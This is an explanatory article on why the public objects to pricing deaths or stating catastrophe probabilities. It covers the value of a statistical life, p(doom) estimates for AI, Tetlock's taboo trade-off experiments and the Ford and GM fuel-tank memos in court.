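# Public objections to pricing catastrophes or stating their odds, and their effect on estimates of AI risk

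## What it means to price a catastrophe or state its odds

Pricing a catastrophe means stating in money how bad it would be, including the deaths. Stating its odds means giving a probability that it will happen. Government agencies, engineers and insurers routinely do both, mostly because they have to choose between precautions that cost different amounts and protect different numbers of people. Some members of the public find it offensive to put a dollar figure on a death, and others doubt that anyone can know the chance of an event that has never happened. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Harford (2026) asked what a sensible estimate of such a risk would look like.

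Institutions have responded to such objections by dropping estimates, keeping them private or rewording them. People now raise the same objections to estimates of AI catastrophe, and it is not obvious how often these objections are the reason a risk goes unestimated or an estimate goes unpublished.

### Expected loss

Analysts multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do to get the expected loss. If a dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting this year and a burst would kill 500 people, the expected loss is half a death a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people have calculated such products since the 17th century, but risk analysts began calling the product "risk" with WASH-1400, a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.

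The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applied the same calculation to AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He wrote that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. His figure treats 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point and multiplies it by the number of people now alive. (A relative cut of 0.1%, which would lower a 10% risk to 9.99%, would save a tenth as many.) The expected loss depends just as much on which lives are counted. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that the loss could include all human life between the catastrophe and the burning out of the sun, which would make the expected loss vastly larger at the same odds.

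Multiplying probability by harm also treats one large disaster as the sum of many small ones, which not everyone accepts. The encyclopedia entry compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected losses are 0.001 and 0.0005 deaths, so the second risk counts as smaller. By this rule, a person who would rather run the first risk, because fifty deaths at once seem worse than fifty separate deaths, is making a mistake, though the preference looks like ordinary caution. The rule also ignores who bears the danger. Giving one person a 90% chance of death counts as better than giving a hundred people a 1% chance each, since 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. Someone can therefore accept the probability and the number of deaths but still reject their product as a measure of the risk.

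### The value of a statistical life

To put an expected loss in dollars, an analyst needs a figure for deaths. The usual one is the value of a statistical life (VSL): what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay, on average, $100 to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group one fewer person would die, on average, and together they would pay $10 million. The same figure comes from a single member of the group:

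VSL = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

Economists get the amounts from surveys, wages, and behaviour such as buying smoke detectors or optional safety equipment for cars. The American radio programme Marketplace (2019) reported the economist Kip Viscusi's calculation that workers earn about $1,000 a year more for taking on a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job. Among 10,000 such workers, one death is expected, and their extra pay totals $10 million. Under EPA (2024) guidelines, analysts add up the small risk reductions that a rule would bring across a population, call the total "statistical lives saved", and convert it to money using the VSL.

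The VSL is a rate of exchange between money and small risks, not the price of a known person's life. EPA rules typically lower a person's yearly risk by 1 in 1,000 at most, and there is no reason to expect the rate to hold when the risk is one in two. Nobody in the EPA's example has agreed to die for $10 million, and the agency states that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. But the name makes it easy to misread the figure that way. The EPA has compared the impression it gives to a mugger's "Your money or your life!" and proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, but according to Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, no new name has yet replaced the old one.

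Pricing a life also requires deciding whose willingness to pay should count. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces two answers. In 1963 Jack Carlson, an economist and former fighter pilot, inferred the value the US Air Force placed on a pilot's life from what it would spend to save one. An ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, at its likely cost and with one to three lives saved a year, implied that commanders valued each life at a minimum of $1.17 million to $9.0 million. Carlson's teacher Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term VSL in 1968, asked "Worth to whom?" His answer was the people who may die. An agency that uses a VSL in Schelling's sense therefore claims to add up the valuations of the people at risk rather than impose its own.

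### Where probabilities come from

A probability may rest on past events, a model of how something fails, or a person's judgement, and readers can't tell which from a figure like 10% alone.

Car insurers calculate risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor noted that choosing the group always involves some judgement, but that for car accidents the choice might change the result by only 20% or so. Engineers can likewise count past failures of a machine part with a long service record, but for a new type of part they have to estimate the failure rate without one.

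When a whole system has never failed, engineers can estimate its chance of failure from the chances that its parts fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how this can go wrong. A factory hall has three safety valves, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But a single fire or maintenance error could disable all three. If such a fire had a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening, the true figure would be about ten thousand times the calculated one. Models are more reliable for purely physical systems. For example, astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the rare large ones.

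AI extinction has no past cases and no accepted model, so estimates of its odds rest on judgement. A person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is commonly called their p(doom). Scribner (2026) explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction by the term, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a figure of 10% to 20% in August 2026 and said in the same interview that people who offer such numbers are reporting a gut feeling.

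Estimates based on judgement can still have value, but they are hard to test when they concern human extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by having them define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Harford observed that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the event is the death of everyone. A good record on other questions helps less than one might hope because, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, scoring rules barely penalise forecasters who overstate rare dangers. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million loses almost no points each time the event fails to occur.

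Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to stating AI risk as a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), he imagines a six-sided die of which only three faces have been seen, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, one in three is a reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the other three. On this view, most of the uncertainty about AI comes from missing evidence, like the unseen faces. An expert who says 25% may have solid evidence on both sides or almost none, and a minister who hears only the number cannot tell which.

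### Three objections

One objection is that the act itself is wrong. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, described people's outrage at taboo trade-offs, which exchange something they hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. Yet the same people often accept the exchange once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic necessity. People can also react with outrage to numbers that nobody meant as a price. In October 2026 the press published a draft AI bill from Anthropic that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. Johnstone (2026), in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, read the threshold as the value that AI companies place on human life. The threshold is a condition for government action and sets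 no exchange rate between lives and dollars, but readers can easily infer one when the two figures appear side by side.

A different complaint is that no evidence supports the number. The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies expertise, so the public takes 10% from an Anthropic research lead for an expert estimate, when no field has a record of predicting such events. Better evidence would answer this complaint, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks it indecent to price deaths. A fair reply is that, even without better evidence, a government deciding whether to pay for a precaution acts on some view of the odds, and nobody can check that view if officials never state it. This is a good reason to write down a guess, as long as it isn't presented as a measurement.

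People may also accept the arithmetic but deny that the speaker has any right to decide for them. The computer scientist Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubted that current kinds of AI system could become superintelligent, but directed much of the piece's anger at a company whose staff describe a lethal danger and keep building it. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, separates the question of who should define and evaluate a risk to society from the question of when anyone may impose it. An absolute right not to be put at risk would be unworkable, since every driver slightly endangers everyone else in town. The right therefore needs exceptions, and moral philosophers have not agreed on a rule for them.

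The issue here is legitimacy, the public's acceptance that an institution may make a judgement and impose its results. Even a well-founded number can lack it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state which restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes them an explanation they could accept, especially when the burden falls unevenly. An institution can also seek legitimacy by consulting people beforehand, but AI developers do not always do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety policy zero on consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable. Schelling's version of the VSL provides some legitimacy, because the valuations come from the people at risk. But it does not settle whether they want their lives in the calculation at all. The sociologist Marion Fourcade, whom Banzhaf cites, argues that the public is entitled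 to reject the whole exercise as demeaning.

### Where estimates stop, and why

An estimate may be missing because nobody has elicited it, which means asking people or AI models for a numerical judgement by a set procedure. In 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled the Policy Analysis Market, a planned exchange for bets on events in the Middle East, before traders could set any prices. Safety rules may also omit the number. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards without any stated probability of harm. In aviation, by contrast, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

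Institutions keep other estimates internal, and outsiders learn of them, if at all, from a lawsuit, a leak or an archive. Still others are public but don't affect decisions. The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA from basing national air quality standards on cost-benefit analysis, which compares an action's gains and costs in money, yet the EPA produced an economic analysis of its particulate standards as early as 1984.

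Moral offence is only one possible reason for an institution to withhold a number. The institution may doubt the method, its lawyers may fear how a court would treat the number, or the number may be bad for business or for a political ally. Each reason should produce a different pattern. If the cause is offence, we would expect the institution to withhold even well-supported numbers, and perhaps to bring them back under a gentler name. If it doubts the method, we would expect it to publish the well-supported numbers and give wide ranges for the rest. If it fears lawsuits, it would probably keep figures out of writing, even where staff discuss them freely. Business or political interests can lead an institution to publish a number as well as to withhold it. Benthall, for example, remarked that the September 2026 warnings came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

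In practice people object for several reasons at once, as in an episode Banzhaf recounts from before the VSL existed. In 1949 the US Air Force asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute it funded, to plan a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers, and in 1950 they recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. They gave the crews' lives no weight because they saw no way to quantify them. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious that the analysis had put no price on those lives. But they also wanted the newer turbojets, which the analysis had rejected. The method was also poor, because it assumed a single strike from North American bases, though the Air Force planned to refuel at bases abroad. RAND cut its next proposal from 100 pages to 16. Its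 economists kept arguing about how to value the crews. For the time being, they worked out which combinations of dollars and lives were possible and left the Air Force to choose.

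## Experiments on taboo trade-offs

Psychologists can study why people object to a decision by inventing one, changing one feature of it, and comparing how people judge the two versions. Nobody can rerun the Air Force's quarrel with RAND this way to find out which of the commanders' objections mattered most.

### Four ways of organising social relations

Alan Fiske, an anthropologist, and Tetlock supplied much of the theory. In *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), they argued that people use four models to deal with each other. In communal sharing, members of a group take what they need and nobody keeps count, as in a close family. Authority ranking puts people in an order, as in an army. In equality matching, people keep things even by taking turns, returning favours or giving each person one vote. Market pricing uses ratios, as in wages, rents and cost-benefit comparisons.

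Each model allows a different amount of arithmetic. Communal sharing only distinguishes members from outsiders. A ranking shows who comes first but not by how much. Equality matching lets people add and subtract, so a car pool member who has driven three times when the others have driven five owes two drives. Only market pricing lets people multiply and divide, which they need to do to weigh unlike things against each other. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a newcomer to the car pool who owns a Mercedes and proposes to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth, because her car is more comfortable. The others could work out whether that is a good deal, as they did when they bought their own cars. Her offer still bothers them because they don't think of a car pool as a market.

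Cultures differ in which model they apply to which things. In 19th-century West Africa, a man could respectably discuss how many brass rods to exchange for a wife, but people would have found an offer of francs for a millet field ridiculous. There is no overarching fifth model for resolving conflicts among the four.

People take offence when someone applies one model to a relationship that they think belongs to another. A son who asks his mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner insults her by implying that she was selling him the meal. Fiske and Tetlock call two values "constitutively incommensurable" when comparing them damages one of them. On this view, a father who names any price for his child has failed as a father. This differs from the difficulty of comparing apples with oranges, because shoppers can compare those without shame.

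Fiske and Tetlock also predicted how much each kind of crossing would offend. They suggested that most cultures esteem communal sharing most, followed by authority ranking, equality matching and market pricing. Moving something down this order offends more than moving it up, and a longer drop offends more than a shorter one. Americans therefore find it worse to sell a kidney for cash, a drop of three steps, than to swap a kidney for an eye, a drop of two. Moving something up is usually acceptable, so people can buy presents to give away, but they can't decently sell the ones they receive. Fiske and Tetlock supported this hypothesis about the ordering mainly with examples, and they expected exceptions. Some Asian cultures, for instance, may value authority ranking above communal sharing.

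Officials still have to make these trade-offs. Every hospital budget sets how much to spend on keeping people alive, but people resent hearing the trade-off stated openly. Officials therefore obscure such choices, postpone them or pass them to someone else, much as RAND did when it left the choice to the Air Force. Fiske and Tetlock thought that reasoning openly about the trade-off was probably the least effective political strategy. If they are right, an agency that publishes the value it places on a life will be blamed more than one that makes the same choice without disclosing it.

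### Sacred values, outrage and cleansing

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues tested part of this theory in five experiments. They called a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary things. This definition describes what people profess, and the researchers noted that the same people's choices may imply a finite price.

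Other psychologists, led by Jonathan Baron, use the term "protected values" for values that people resist trading off, especially for money. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) report in *What's bad is easy* that, in Baron's research, people who hold such values often treat one violation as being as bad as a hundred, care who commits it, and regard avoiding it as a moral duty. Expected loss depends on counting violations, so it is of little use to someone who holds a value in this way.

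Tetlock and colleagues predicted two reactions when somebody weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one. *Moral outrage* combines harsh judgements of the person's character, anger or contempt, and a wish to punish the person, and sometimes also those who fail to punish them. *Moral cleansing* means doing something to reaffirm the value, and they expected it even from people who had only thought about the trade-off.

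The first experiment used 127 students recruited from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. They included 34 who were classed as liberals, 30 as conservatives, 14 as Marxist socialists and 12 as libertarians. The students judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body parts for transplant, adoption rights for orphans and a stand-in to serve one's jail sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians barely reacted to either. Socialists found the routine purchases more offensive than the other groups did, and liberals minded paying doctors and lawyers more than conservatives did. So people in the same country at the same time can disagree about which exchanges are taboo.

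The researchers measured cleansing by asking the students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading about the taboo purchases and half afterwards. Liberals' average willingness was 4.35 when asked before and 5.68 when asked after, while conservatives averaged 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who liked the proposal, or to socialists, who were strongly against it.

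Tetlock and colleagues took this as a sign that merely contemplating the purchases had made people feel tainted. But they acknowledged a simpler explanation, which is that the list may have reminded students that some people want such markets and so made the campaign seem more urgent. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and it recorded only what the students said they were willing to do.

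### A child's life against a million dollars

In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In the taboo version, he must weigh a life against money. Johnny, aged five, needs a liver transplant that will cost the hospital $1 million, and Robert can either save him or spend the money on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, there is one liver and two equally sick boys, so Robert must choose between two lives.

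The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after long thought. Each of the three features had two versions, making eight stories, and each participant read one. The averages below are again on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more outrage.

| What Robert weighed | Saved Johnny | Did not save Johnny | Decided easily and quickly | Decided with difficulty and slowly |
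|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against money | 2.45 | 5.41 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | 3.72 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Unsurprisingly, participants condemned Robert for keeping the money, but their judgement also depended on how long he deliberated. They thought better of him for agonising when two boys needed the same liver, but worse of him when the alternative to saving Johnny was money. The harshest average rating, 5.71, was for choosing the hospital's other needs after long thought, and the mildest, 1.51, was for quickly saving Johnny. Even when Robert saved Johnny, participants judged him more harshly if he had thought about it for a long time.

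They also wanted to punish him slightly more in the taboo version, by dismissing him or ending a friendship with him (an average of 3.01 against 2.67). The researchers measured moral cleansing as willingness to help a campaign for organ donation, which averaged 4.88 after the taboo story and 4.06 after the tragic one. Willingness was close to its highest when Robert had hesitated over the money and then saved the boy. The researchers suggested, after seeing the result, that these readers had no strong grounds for outrage but felt that it had been a close call.

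The story changed the difficulty and the duration of the decision together, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants disliked the time Robert took or the fact that he was torn. Either could be a sensible clue to his character, because a man who has to think hard about whether a child is worth $1 million may well make a worse choice next time. If participants were predicting how Robert would behave in future, their answers can be explained without a sense of contamination.

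The story also differs from most public pricing of lives because Johnny is a known child, not a statistical life. Outrage at Robert is therefore good evidence of how people react to a price on a known life, but weaker evidence of how they would react to an air-pollution rule, unless they mistake the VSL for a price on a known life. Other researchers have used mock juries to test reactions to companies that weigh safety costs against deaths.

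### Statistics that people refuse to use

Tetlock and colleagues separated objections to a probability from objections to a price, which are easy to confuse, by devoting two experiments to what they called forbidden base rates. A base rate is the frequency of something in a group, such as the share of a town's houses that burn each year. It is forbidden if a statistician would use it without hesitation but a moral or political community finds it deeply offensive.

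In the third experiment, 199 students judged an insurance executive deciding where to sell home insurance. In three towns, 10% of houses suffer damage from fire or break-ins each year, and in three others fewer than 1% do. Some students read only that. Others also learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black and the low-risk towns 85% White. The researchers later added a version in which the high-risk towns were 85% White. They had used a questionnaire on racial attitudes to sort the students into liberals, moderates and conservatives.

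Students rated, from 1 to 9, whether the executive should charge the same price everywhere. Liberals who read that the high-risk towns were mostly Black averaged 6.60, significantly higher than every other group, including liberals who read the same accident figures with no mention of race. The next highest average was 4.94, among moderates who had read the same version. Conservatives gave much the same answers whichever race lived in the risky towns, which counted against the theory that they would use the figures as an excuse to charge Black customers more.

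The students then learned whether the executive had decided to charge everyone the same or to sell only in the low-risk towns. Their outrage scores, the sum of seven ratings, could range from 7 to 63. Outrage averaged 32.0 when the executive sold only in low-risk towns and 17.7 when the executive charged everyone the same. Liberals were angriest when the executive refused to serve mostly Black towns (44.6). But moderates who had read nothing about race still averaged 35.7 when the executive refused to serve the risky towns. The gap between these two groups fell just short of statistical significance. Much of the anger was about leaving people without insurance, and race added to it.

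Liberal students held that the company should not use the figures even if they were true, and should not charge different prices even if that made more money. On a combined score for these two moral reasons (from 2 to 18), they averaged 11.4, against 8.2 for moderates and conservatives together. They were no more likely than the others to dispute the accuracy of the figures, or to argue that equal treatment would make more money in the long run. Better evidence would not have changed their minds, because they believed the figures and still objected to using them.

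The fourth experiment tested people who had already used such a number. The 330 participants played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio, where the yearly chance of fire damage was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 or 1 in 100, depending on the neighbourhood. The premiums that would earn a fair profit were proportional to the risk, at $100, $200 and $1,000. A flat rate would be $430. Each participant set a price for a homeowner in the riskiest area. Some then learned that Black residents made up 10% of the safest neighbourhood, 30% of the middle one and 70% of the riskiest.

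When participants could change their price, 27 of 52 liberals lowered it, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals cut theirs by $190 on average and the other two groups by $22. Eleven people raised the price, nine of them conservatives. Liberals who had learned about the racial pattern also expressed more interest in a rally for racial equality and in events such as an African American art show, scoring 13.8 out of 18, against 10.6 for liberals who had not. Learning about race explained more of the variation in cleansing (21%) than the taboo trades had in the first two experiments (8% and 7%). The researchers thought this was because participants had now used the offending figure themselves, though the tasks and the measures of cleansing also differed.

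These liberals were also somewhat more willing than others to help look for a missing student, a task unrelated to race. This seems more like a general wish to do something good than an attempt to repair the particular value they had breached, which was the researchers' explanation. The researchers also considered whether one act of repair might reduce the need for another, so that people who could first correct the price would do less moral cleansing. They found no sign of this, or of a similar effect in the fifth experiment.

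### Offence at a what-if

In that last experiment, some of the 225 students judged claims about how the life of Jesus could have gone differently, such as that he would have formed a very different personality if Joseph had not believed the angel and had left Mary. A control group judged claims with the same logic about ordinary people, for example that a child whose father leaves home early will develop differently. Neither set of claims involved money or group statistics. Christian fundamentalists resisted the claims about Jesus far more than moderate believers did (7.4 against 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 9). Their outrage averaged 5.40, compared with 3.31 among fundamentalists who read the everyday claims. Fundamentalists reacted to the everyday claims no differently from other participants.

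This experiment comes closest of the five to stating odds, because the fundamentalists objected to a claim that events could easily have turned out differently. It also complicates the lesson of the insurance study, in which the liberal students accepted the figures but refused to use them. The fundamentalists denied that the what-ifs were plausible at all. Someone who hears only "that could never have happened" can't tell whether the speaker is protecting a sacred belief or disagreeing about the facts. These students were probably doing both, since anyone who believes that God planned the life of Jesus has a reason to think that chance couldn't have changed it. An institution's stated doubts about a method are ambiguous in the same way.

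### Rewording the trade-off

In 2003, Tetlock called the moral limits on thought "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible" because people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone reframes it as routine or tragic.

Robert's case suggests how this might work. The story describes the $1 million as money for equipment and doctors, which hospitals use to keep patients alive, so Robert could truthfully say that he was weighing Johnny against other patients. He could also call the decision an ordinary matter of allocating a budget. The experiment gives a rough idea of how much the tragic description might reduce outrage. Outrage averaged 5.41 when Johnny lost out to the hospital's other needs and 3.81 when he lost out to another boy. But the second story changed the facts as well as the words, and a real boy on the waiting list is a stronger reason to turn Johnny down than a promise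 to spend money well.

People who accept the reworded trade-off may have learned that refusing it would lead to other deaths. That is a good reason to change their minds, and an agency does the public a service by explaining what else its money could buy. But the gentler wording may instead have hidden the trade-off from them. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving everyone the same facts about where the money would go and changing only the label. The difference matters for judging the EPA's proposal to use the term "mortality risk reduction", which would rename the figure without changing how it is calculated.

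### Easy to answer, unpleasant to face

Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, predicted that people would find taboo trade-offs easy to decide, even if they recoil from them, because a person who treats one option as sacred doesn't have to weigh it against the other. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* gives the example of people who don't drink, who never have to ask whether they have had enough.

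Hanselmann and Tanner analysed the answers of 83 students at the University of Zurich, who made three choices each and rated them from 1 to 7 for difficulty and unpleasantness. In one taboo choice, the head of a village hit by a severe flood had to decide between better flood protection and a facelift for the village square. The routine choice was between two jobs. On average, students found the taboo choices slightly easier than the routine one (2.34 against 2.89) but slightly more unpleasant (3.28 against 2.90). Tragic choices, between two things the students held sacred, were by far the hardest (5.25) and the most unpleasant (4.75).

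The result for tragic choices is clear and fits readers' approval of Robert for agonising over two boys. The result for taboo choices is less certain, because neither of the two taboo scenarios clearly shows the whole pattern. The flood choice was easy (1.83), but its score for unpleasantness (2.58) was below the job choice's average. The choice involving safety at work was unpleasant (3.98), but about as difficult as choosing a job (2.85). The flood choice may have been easy because nearly everyone strongly preferred flood protection to a smarter square, rather than because it involved a sacred value. Hanselmann and Tanner ran a second experiment with better measures of difficulty and emotion, and concluded from both experiments that their prediction held.

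Lichtenstein and colleagues asked why people reject such proposals. They gave 248 people, mostly students in Oregon, 11 scenarios each from a set of 22. In one, a car company decides against a recall because repairs would cost a lot per life saved. In another, a state leaves a dangerous road alone to save money. Four scenarios were neutral counterparts of taboo ones. For example, an insurer charged Black customers more than White ones in the taboo version, and smokers more than non-smokers in the neutral version. Participants said how much they approved of each decision and what payment or saving would persuade them to accept it. They also rated possible reasons for disapproval, including disgust, moral wrongness, too little information and distrust of the managers.

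The researchers concluded that emotion was the main driver of taboo responses. People expressed their disapproval consistently whichever way they were asked, including in dollars. But the dollar answers were better read as a measure of attitude than as a price. Someone who demands millions to approve of a plan may be rejecting it on a form that only accepts dollar amounts. Economists who use surveys to value lives or landscapes could mistake such an answer for data about willingness to pay. In earlier surveys about environmental damage, some respondents refused more openly, filling the margins with complaints about the researchers' insensitivity.

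Disapproval driven by emotion can still be reasonable. Many of the scenarios describe organisations that leave people in danger to save money, and a person could be angry about that without objecting to the cost calculation. Robert's long deliberation is better evidence of a taboo on weighing such trade-offs at all, because the length of his deliberation varied while the outcome stayed the same.

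### From prices and group statistics to the odds of a disaster

None of these studies measured how people react to a stated probability of mass death. The participants, mostly students, judged trade-offs, unequal treatment and challenges to a religious story. How well the findings apply to estimates of AI catastrophe depends on the purpose of the estimate.

These findings apply most directly to estimates of AI risk when someone puts a money value on the deaths. Doing so applies market pricing to human life, which Fiske and Tetlock would expect to offend people. Stating a probability alone involves no exchange. Participants in the Columbus experiment set prices from odds of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and few people outside the liberal group changed their price even after learning about race. The experiment gives no evidence of a general taboo on putting numbers on misfortune. People objected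 to particular uses of the numbers, especially those that burdened people who were already badly off.

A probability can become part of an exchange, however, if the person stating it is also taking the risk on other people's behalf. When a researcher at an AI company says there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and the company keeps building it, listeners may infer that the company has weighed their lives against its product and chosen the product. Newport's anger at Anthropic is consistent with this, but also with an ordinary objection to being put at risk without consent, which requires no taboo on calculation.

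Tetlock and colleagues' methods could help distinguish these reactions. Researchers could present the same 10% estimate as coming from a forecaster with no stake in AI or from a company that profits from it. They could also give the same odds for an asteroid strike, for which there is better evidence. If people were equally offended in every case, the likely cause would be the number itself. If only the company's estimate angered them, the cause would more likely be the company's conduct. If they accepted the asteroid estimate but dismissed both AI estimates, doubt about the evidence would be the better explanation.

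## Cost-benefit memos and risk warnings as evidence in court

Lawyers can use a company's estimate of deaths as evidence that it knew of a danger and would pay little to remove it. American carmakers learned this from lawsuits over car fires. The best-known example is a memo that Ford staff wrote in 1973, although the usual story about it is largely wrong.

### The Ford memo

In that story, Ford knew that its small Pinto tended to catch fire in rear-end collisions, and worked out that paying for the deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair. The magazine Mother Jones (1977) printed the arithmetic, which concerned a change to stop vehicles leaking fuel when they rolled over. Ford's analysts expected it to prevent 180 deaths from burns, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued these at $200,000, $67,000 and $700 each:

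Benefits = (180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) = $49.5 million

Changing 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks at $11 each would cost about $137 million, nearly three times as much.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". According to a summary of the article on Overlawyered, a blog critical of product-liability lawsuits, the memo was about American cars in general and not the Pinto. Ford's sales support this, since it sold far fewer than 12.5 million vehicles a year. Ford prepared the analysis for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to argue against a proposed standard. The $200,000 figure came from NHTSA's own estimate of what a road death costs society, according to the blog Professor Nerdster.

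That figure decided the result, because with the other values unchanged, the repair would have been worth its cost at anything above about $690,000 a death. NHTSA had added up the losses that follow a death, which usually gives a much lower figure than the VSL. The $10 million VSL that Kip Viscusi derived from workers' pay in 2019 is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices, which would have put the benefits above $300 million, more than twice the cost. A better cost-benefit analysis would therefore have favoured the repair, and readers who find the memo callous may be objecting to the low price as much as to the pricing of lives.

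### What the Grimshaw jury punished

In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car rear-ended it. The driver, Lilly Gray, died from her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe disfigurement. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the lower figure in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

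The 1973 memo can't have influenced the design of a car that Ford built in October 1971. The appeal judges didn't mention it when they explained why the jury could find that Ford had acted with malice. They relied on crash tests in which the fuel tank failed at 21 miles per hour, and on testimony from Harley Copp, a former Ford executive, that senior managers knew about the problem and went ahead to save money. They also cited an April 1971 report, known as exhibit 125, in which Ford engineers recommended delaying the fitting of protective covers or bladders to fuel tanks from 1974 to 1976. These would cost $4 to $8 each, and the delay would save $20.9 million.

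The judges described Ford as "engaging in a cost-benefit analysis balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", although their account of exhibit 125 mentions only the savings and no price on a life. Leaving the deaths out of that report did not help Ford, because the jury could combine the savings with the crash tests and draw its own conclusion.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, explains that the jury wanted Ford to pay more than the $124 million it had earned from the Pinto. The jury didn't base the size of the award on a dollar value for life either.

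### General Motors and the Malibu

Jurors did see such a memo in a case against General Motors (GM), and it came much closer to the legend about Ford. In the 1973 memo, GM engineer Ed Ivey calculated that deaths in fuel fires cost $2.40 a car. According to the socialist news site WSWS (1999), jurors also heard that moving the Chevrolet Malibu's fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car, and that GM had decided against it because settling lawsuits was cheaper.

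Patricia Anderson, her four children and a friend were burned when another car hit their 1979 Malibu on Christmas Eve 1993. They sued GM, and on 9 July 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded them $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. Six weeks later a judge reduced the total to $1.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Files Appeal of $1.2-Billion Verdict, Calling Trial Unfair*. GM appealed and then settled on undisclosed terms, Overlawyered noted in August 2003.

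In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi blamed the award partly on GM's explicit analysis of fire risks and repair costs. The law professor Gregory Keating, quoted in The Seattle Times' *$4.9 Billion Awarded In Exploding Gas Tank Case* (1999), attributed it to outrage at GM's conduct. The verdict fits both explanations. GM also complained that the judge had kept jurors from hearing that a speeding drunk driver caused the crash, or that the Malibu was among the safest cars on the road at the time, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *GM appeals US$1.2bn Malibu award*. Had jurors heard this, they might have been less angry about the memo.

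### Mock jurors

Viscusi ran an experiment to isolate the effect of the analysis. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident, and varied whether and how the company had analysed the risk. In the working paper of *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi 2000), he reported that weighing risk against cost made punitive awards more frequent. In the abstract of the published version, he claimed only that even a sound analysis did not make such awards less likely.

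Jurors also imposed larger penalties on companies that had followed government procedures and used a higher dollar value for a life. Viscusi attributed this to anchoring, people's tendency to choose a sum close to a number they have just heard. A juror who learns that the company valued a life at several million dollars may treat that figure as a starting point for the penalty.

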